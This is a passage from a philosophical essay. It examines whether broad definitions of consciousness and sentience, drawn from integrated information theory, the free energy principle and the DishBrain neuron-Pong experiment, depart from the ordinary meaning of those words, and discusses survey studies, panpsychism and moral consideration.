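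Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong version of integrated information theory, on which experience is identical to the structure the mathematics describes, from a weak version, which only looks for measures that vary with consciousness in particular settings. The weak version is much easier to test, but it can't establish whether groups are conscious. Researchers can check the magnetic pulse measure against what people report when they wake up, but they have no comparable check for a school of fish. Only the strong version is meant to apply to everything, and its central quantity is undefined for most systems.

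### Attempts to join the two theories

Under the free energy principle, a system's internal states encode probabilistic beliefs about something outside it, whereas the probabilities in integrated information theory concern the system's own past and future states. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* nevertheless compares the two informally, and argues that systems with Markov blankets satisfy the five axioms integrated information theory had at the time. One axiom is that an experience is a unified whole, and each internal state likewise corresponds to a single belief, even if that belief is about many things.

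This comparison is too loose to connect the principle with phi, because a single probability distribution can describe unrelated things. Engel and Malone mention a digital camera with a million light sensors, which has a phi of zero because each sensor responds independently. One distribution could still describe all the sensors. The treatment of exclusion is also loose. Friston, Wiese and Hobson match that axiom to the fact that someone who expects to be at one temperature does not also expect to be at another. That does not address whether a person and a group can both be conscious. They suggest that numerical studies might show that minimising free energy maximises phi, but report none.

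Safron (2020), in *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness*, combines the theories by adding a condition. A system with high integrated information is conscious only if it also models itself and its world from a point of view, coherently in space, time and cause and effect. Safron thinks that all mammals meet this condition, and perhaps all vertebrates and some insects. Aaronson's grid does not meet it, nor does a single particle, though integrated information theory allows a particle to be minimally conscious. A group would presumably need a point of view of its own, and none of the studies of phi in groups looked for one. Safron also hypothesises that phi reflects how well a system can minimise free energy.

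*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) uses maximum caliber, a method of assigning probabilities to whole histories of a system as evenly as the known constraints allow. Ann and Ben have four possible states between them, so they have 16 possible histories over two successive moments, but their rule permits only four of these. Kearney defines information as the distance between what a system actually does and the even spread of histories. From this he derives the probability distributions that version 3.0 uses to describe a system's causes and effects. Active inference can also be formulated in terms of maximum caliber for systems that follow the kind of noisy equation used for the three rooms, so the two frameworks share a mathematical basis, at least in these versions.

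Kearney also proves that, in certain models, information in this sense equals prediction error. A system that learns to predict better would then have less information of this kind, so the result does not prove that minimising free energy maximises phi, and may even be evidence for the opposite. Some experiments Kearney cites on neurons grown in a dish seem to fit this. Phi rose and then fell as the neurons adapted to their input, and was closely correlated (0.88) with how much their supposed beliefs were changing. If that pattern is general, phi may be highest while a system is still learning. A colony that had adapted perfectly to its surroundings could then have a low phi, even though it would be a great success by the standard of the free energy principle.

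## Whether these definitions of consciousness depart from what the word means

One could settle whether ant colonies are conscious in a single sentence, by defining "conscious" as "performing inference". Under the free energy principle colonies and bacteria both perform inference, so both would be conscious by definition. But we would still not know whether a colony feels hungry. The worry about broad theories of consciousness is that they rely on an argument like this one:

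1. Anything that performs inference is conscious.
2. Bacteria perform inference.
3. So bacteria are conscious.
4. Anything conscious feels something.
5. So bacteria feel something.

Premise 1 is true by definition if "conscious" means "performing inference", and premise 4 is true by definition if it means "having felt experience". In each case, the other premise needs evidence. The argument seems to need none only because the word changes meaning between steps 3 and 4, a mistake philosophers call equivocation. Someone can avoid it by keeping to one meaning and defending the premise that then needs support, which amounts to defending the kind of bridge principle List asked for.

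### Definitions in the free energy literature

The glossary in Friston's 2018 essay on viruses and vegans defines consciousness as "the process of (approximate Bayesian) inference". A note above the glossary warns that the technical meanings of such terms can differ from their everyday ones.

Friston does not keep to this definition. It would make viruses conscious, but he denies in the same essay that they are, though he still calls the virus and the vegan two sorts of "sentient creatures". He seems to rely on our ordinary idea of which things are conscious, and to correct the definition when it includes too much. I think this counts in his favour, because it makes his proposal about temporal depth a claim about consciousness in the usual sense, and that claim could turn out to be false.

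In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, Friston, Wiese and Hobson use "sentience" to mean only being "responsive to sensory impressions". Any system with sensory states meets this definition. A pebble would qualify if we counted its surface temperature as a sensory state, as van Es and Kirchhoff did. Friston, Wiese and Hobson don't equivocate, because they say what they mean by the word. They reasonably hope that responsiveness will help to explain how conscious organisms evolved, but an ingredient of consciousness need not itself be conscious.

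Many other researchers use "sentience" to mean feeling. Powell and Mikhalevich (2020) describe this as the standard practice of the journal *Animal Sentience*. Seth avoids the word in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad.

### Neurons that learned to play Pong

The best-known dispute about the word began when Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) described a system called DishBrain in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. They put roughly a million cells, either cortical cells from mouse embryos or neurons grown from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. They connected the chip to a simple version of the arcade game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball.

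The researchers used eight electrodes to signal the ball's position to the neurons. The location of the stimulation indicated the ball's height, and the frequency, between 4 and 40 pulses a second, indicated its distance from the paddle. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. The researchers fixed these areas in advance, so the neurons had to adapt to them.

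Kagan and colleagues couldn't reward a dish of neurons with food, so they took their feedback rule from the free energy principle. If neurons act to avoid surprising input, they should learn to avoid whatever causes it. When the paddle hit the ball, the electrodes delivered the same brief, regular burst each time. When it missed, they delivered four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.

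Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions and compared the average number of hits per rally in the first five minutes with the average in the next fifteen.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Did play improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| A chip with culture fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
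| Random noise from a computer | 38 | No |

The human neurons did worse at first than the mouse neurons, the empty chips and the random noise, but in the last fifteen minutes they did better than all three. Kidney cells, which are not electrically active, showed no improvement. Random noise moved the paddle the most but did no better than the other controls, so the neurons didn't improve just by moving the paddle more.

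In a further 486 sessions, the researchers varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual feedback, including unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Others got a pause without stimulation instead, although the ball still restarted in a random direction. A third group got no feedback, and the ball bounced and carried on after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over time. The cultures that got a pause did better than those with no feedback, perhaps because a random restart is itself unpredictable.

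The evidence for the free energy principle is weaker than the evidence for learning. Kagan and colleagues measured how disordered the neurons' firing was, as a stand-in for average surprisal. The disorder was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted. But it rose even more after silence, which taught the neurons less effectively. They call their results supportive but not conclusive. They also mention a more familiar mechanism, in which regular stimulation stabilises the connections between neurons and irregular stimulation disrupts them. The cultures also didn't reliably remember what they had learned from one day to the next.

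### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues write that their cultures would meet the formal definition of sentience, which they take from Friston, Wiese and Hobson, through "adaptive internal processes". If responsiveness alone were enough, neurons that fired when stimulated would be sentient even if they never hit a ball, and the game would be unnecessary. Elsewhere in the paper, they set a stricter standard for behaving sentiently, which is that a system has to learn how it and its surroundings affect each other and infer what its actions will do. The experiment is relevant to this stricter standard, but a system could meet it too without feeling anything.

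Thirty scientists challenged the paper's key claim, that the cultures displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior", in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They also defended the negative reaction of many scientists to the paper.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They denied trying to oversell their work or create a media buzz, and said they had meant the word "sentience" to be "deflationary". They said it has a technical meaning in their field, just as "surprise" and "belief" do. They had added a clear definition after comments on an earlier draft. They agreed with their critics that definitions matter, and proposed that papers include glossaries until scientists settle on a common vocabulary.

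A glossary helps people who read the paper, but most people will see only the title or a news story about it. According to the reply, under 9% of the response was negative, and some of this came from people worried about the creation of "zombies". That figure doesn't measure how many people understood what "sentience" meant.

The deflationary reading also makes the title less interesting than the experiment, because researchers already knew that neurons respond to stimulation. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the work "super cool" but not surprising, since networks in the brain learn in this way, and reassured the public that it was not "SciFi style intelligence in a dish". The new finding was that neurons in a dish had learned to pursue a goal in a game, which can be described without the word "sentience". *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological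 Neural Cultures* (2025), a later study that uses DishBrain data, describes the system as showing "simple biological intelligence".

Other writers have moved from DishBrain to questions about feeling. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (2023) discusses it in relation to phenomenal consciousness in networks of living neurons. It is reasonable to ask whether such networks feel anything, but the Pong results help answer that question only if this kind of learning is evidence of feeling. Defining sentience as responsiveness can't show that it is.

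### How people talk about companies

Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about consciousness*, studied how people ordinarily use words for mental states. They had people rate sentences about an imaginary company, Acme, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Some sentences ascribed beliefs, intentions and similar states to Acme, such as intending to release a new product. Others ascribed experiences, such as feeling excruciating pain.

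The sentences about beliefs and intentions had average ratings between 5.2 and 6.6, and those about experiences had average ratings between 2.1 and 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to companies. In another of their studies, people were willing to say that a company "is upset about the court's recent ruling" (5.3) but not that it "is feeling upset" (1.9).

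In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery suspected a simpler explanation, that people may find it odd to call a company depressed because it can't do what depressed people do. Companies can't cry, smile or lie awake at night. Sytsma and Machery repeated the first study with 51 students and asked another 22 to rate sentences about behaviour.

| Sentences about Acme | Example | Average rating |
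|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and intentions | It wants to change its corporate image | 6.0 |
| Experiences | It is getting depressed | 2.4 |
| Things companies do | It is building a new factory | 6.5 |
| Things only individuals do | It is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.5 |

The first two rows confirm Knobe and Prinz's main finding. The last two show that people also reject sentences about companies for reasons unrelated to consciousness, so the finding doesn't establish that people have the philosophers' concept.

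Sytsma and Machery also noticed that Knobe and Prinz's two sentences about being upset differed in more than the word "feeling", because only one mentioned the court's ruling. When they moved this phrase to the other sentence, "feeling upset" scored 3.9 and "upset" 3.0, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They did the same for regret, but the swap wasn't an ideal test either, because some students then had to rate "Acme Corporation regrets", which is barely English.

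In their last, fairer study, they told 48 students about a stockbroker who describes depression as a drop in activity that gives time to reflect on mistakes, and says Acme is in this state. Some students then rated the sentence "Acme Corporation is depressed" and others rated "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed". The average ratings were 4.1 and 4.0, so the word "feeling" made no detectable difference, although a study of this size could have missed a small one.

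People may not be talking about a group mind when they accept that Acme believes something. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, question the idea that people see a deep divide between thoughts, which they ascribe to companies and robots, and feelings, which they ascribe only to things with the right kind of body. They argue that people who ascribe a mental state to a group often mean its members. "The orchestra is nervous", for instance, normally means that the musicians are nervous. If people interpret the sentences about Acme this way, their ratings are weak evidence of whether they think a company could have a mind of its own.

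Usage also varies between cultures. In a 2010 study, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found participants in Hong Kong more willing than those in the United States to ascribe experiences to groups. According to Soyo_Kim's (2025) notes, the paper opens by observing that the question "What is it like to be Microsoft?" would leave most philosophers and students looking perplexed. If that reaction is partly cultural, it is a poor reason to deny that groups can be conscious. Block's case against functionalism relies on a similar reaction to his nation of China example.

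Knobe and Prinz also asked about a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. People mostly agreed that the chair could feel happy or sad (5.6), but not that Acme could (1.8). So people don't require something to look human before they ascribe feelings to it. Knobe and Prinz suggest that people may instead resist ascribing feelings to anything made up of other agents, which would be an everyday version of an anti-nesting principle. Sytsma and Machery reply that the chair complains and makes requests as an individual would.

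They recommended comparing a person with a simple robot that behaves in the same way. In the study that followed, philosophers tended to deny that the robot saw red or felt pain, whereas other people tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain. This result gives some support to those who favour broad definitions. If most people don't group seeing and pain under a single concept of experience, there may be no settled everyday meaning of "conscious" for a new definition to violate. But the same people refused to ascribe pain to a robot that behaved as if it were in pain, so they don't treat responsiveness as enough for pain, at least.

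Seth points out that linguistic consensus does not determine whether something is conscious. Even if everyone agreed that Acme could feel pain, Acme might not feel any. Researchers can use surveys to learn what people mean when they ask whether a colony is conscious, but not to find out whether it is conscious.

### Thirty conversations about consciousness

In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch recalls about thirty informal conversations he had between 2008 and 2018, mostly with academics in fields such as cognitive science, AI and mathematics. He asked them whether they were conscious and how they could tell. When they answered with words like "awareness" or "experience", he asked them to describe the structure of the process they meant, in enough detail that one could in principle check for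 it in another mind. Most of the conversations lasted one to three hours.

Critch remembers 17 different answers, none from more than about three people. They included introspection, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, being awake, knowing where one's limbs are, and the feeling that one's mind is located behind one's eyes. More than 80% of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised. He concludes that people use "consciousness" for whatever they find within themselves and value for its own sake, so they can all agree that conscious beings matter while meaning different things by the word. He calls this a "conflationary alliance" because the agreement depends on treating several concepts as one.

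Critch took few notes and admits that he was working from memory. A commenter raised a more basic objection: Critch had ruled out the words that best express what people have in common. The commenter argued that most people could agree that to be conscious is to experience things, and still disagree about how experience works. Before anyone discovered atoms, people would have given many accounts of what a stone was made of, but they would all have been talking about stone. Critch replied that his subjects gave coherent descriptions of processes that almost certainly occur in their minds, so he saw no reason to think they were all failing to describe something else.

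I think the commenter is right. If you asked thirty people to describe a headache without using the word "pain", some would mention pressure and others throbbing or a dislike of bright light, but this would not show that "headache" has several meanings. Even if Critch is right, his results don't help someone who defines consciousness as inference, because nearly all the answers he lists are about something people notice or feel in themselves, and none is that consciousness is just updating probabilities or responding to stimuli.

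### When scientists may change the meaning of a word

Scientists often improve on everyday concepts. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench, but a thermometer shows that they are at the same temperature, and we now accept that our hands mislead us. The scientific concept of temperature was a good revision because it still classifies the clear cases correctly, such as ice being colder than boiling water, and because physicists can explain the mistake about the railing, which feels colder because metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does.

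The definition of consciousness as inference does much worse by this standard. During dreamless sleep, your brain still regulates your breathing and temperature, which the free energy principle describes as inference. The definition therefore implies that you are conscious when, as far as anyone can tell, you experience nothing. A defender could insist that you are conscious even then, but would have to explain why we had all been mistaken, as physicists can for the railing. Theories that add further conditions, such as temporal depth, have a better chance of separating sleep from waking, so it makes sense to test them as hypotheses about consciousness.

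A technical definition can give a word a new use without revising its ordinary meaning. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase perfectly still does no work on it. This definition of "work" is useful, and nobody concludes from it that holding the suitcase takes no effort. Kagan and colleagues in effect defend "sentience" as a term of this kind. Their defence is fair as long as nobody draws the usual conclusions from the word, but people are much more likely to do so with "sentience" than with "work", because scientists who study animals use "sentience" to mean feeling.

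Defenders of broad terms can also say that such terms guide research. The idea that neurons avoid surprise led Kagan and colleagues to a feedback rule that worked, and Rouleau and Levin use a broad idea of mind to look for learning in tissues. But researchers can study what several things have in common without using the name of one for all of them. Chemists discovered that burning and rusting are both forms of oxidation, and did not need to call rusting a kind of burning. Biologists can likewise compare bacteria with brains in terms of responsiveness or inference, and leave open which of them feel anything.

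### Two kinds of panpsychism

The worry about changed meanings applies more to some people who think consciousness is widespread than to others. Mike Smith, who writes the blog SelfAwarePatterns, distinguishes two kinds of panpsychism. Fundamental panpsychists believe consciousness is a simple, irreducible property of all matter. Naturalistic panpsychists believe we can explain consciousness in physical and functional terms, but they see no sharp line between the systems that have it and those that don't, and conclude that it is far more common than people assume.

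When Goff, a fundamental panpsychist, says that an electron has experience, he uses the word in Nagel's sense and means that there is something it is like to be an electron. His claim may be false, but it keeps the word's meaning. The same is true of Schwitzgebel's argument about whether the United States is conscious. Naturalistic panpsychists are more open to the objection that they have changed the meaning, since some of them reach their conclusion by widening the concept.

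Smith uses a hierarchy to explain the problem. At the bottom are simple interactions with the environment, followed by reflexes and other automatic behaviour, models of the body and its surroundings, models of cause and effect, and finally models of all these processes. If we call everything from the bottom level up "conscious", then nearly everything is conscious. Smith calls this a "pyrrhic" victory, because we would still want to know what is special about humans and other animals, and would be "largely right back where we started".

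Smith doesn't think naturalistic panpsychism is necessarily false, and compares it to pantheism as a poetic way of describing nature. But he warns that people may confuse it with the fundamental kind. One of his readers complained that the "pan" in "panpsychism" has to mean something, so a view on which the smallest particles have no experience is not panpsychism. Smith replied that we can debate what people commonly mean by a term, but not which definition is the true one. That seems right, and it applies to "conscious" as well. The objection to a broad definition has to be that people may draw conclusions from it that were justified only for the old meaning, not that the definition is false.

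### Whether moral concern carries over

The conclusion people are most likely to draw from defining bacteria as conscious is that bacteria deserve moral consideration. This may seem to follow because many of us think that conscious beings deserve some consideration, and almost all the people Critch interviewed said they valued whatever they called consciousness.

Defining consciousness as inference doesn't show that inference matters morally, because what we care about is the feeling. We allow surgeons to cut into an anaesthetised patient who would otherwise be in agony. Under the free energy principle, the patient's body keeps performing inference throughout the operation. If inference were what mattered, the anaesthetic would make much less moral difference than it does. Someone could still argue that inference matters for its own sake, but that would be a new moral claim that needs its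 own reasons.

In DishBrain, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after every miss under the usual rule. If they found this unpleasant, the researchers were punishing them thousands of times and would have had a strong reason to look for another method. If the neurons only responded to it, the researchers did them no more harm than a programmer does to a spam filter by correcting it. The neurons are "sentient" in Kagan and colleagues' sense either way, so we can't infer from the label whether they found the stimulation unpleasant. *Playing Brains* (2023) examines the ethical challenges of what it calls "silicon sentience" in DishBrain, and Kagan and colleagues report that they have discussed the term with independent ethicists.

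Using the word broadly could also harm animals. Brooks Pribac objects to calling the complex behaviour of plants "sentience" when there is no evidence that plants have pleasant or unpleasant states. People who are used to hearing that lettuces are sentient may take it less seriously when they hear that pigs are. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, who had proposed that plants might be sentient, agree that the debate needs clear terms but warn against judging plants and animals by different standards. Both concerns are reasonable, and one can meet both by applying the same standard to plants and animals and asking for evidence of feeling in each case.

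A reviewer of Critch's essay rejected his method but found it plausible that people have an incentive to fight over how widely the word "consciousness" applies, because it comes up so often in arguments about moral worth. Critch suggests avoiding the word in some of these conversations and talking about "intrinsically valued cognition" instead. This would at least make people say what they value, though people who value different things would still disagree about whom to protect.

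O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues removed scouts from ant colonies, which may have hurt the ants, the colonies, both or neither. Someone who is unsure could reasonably want such experiments to be as gentle as possible, because the ants or the colony might feel something. Calling a colony's inferences consciousness would not change how likely that is.
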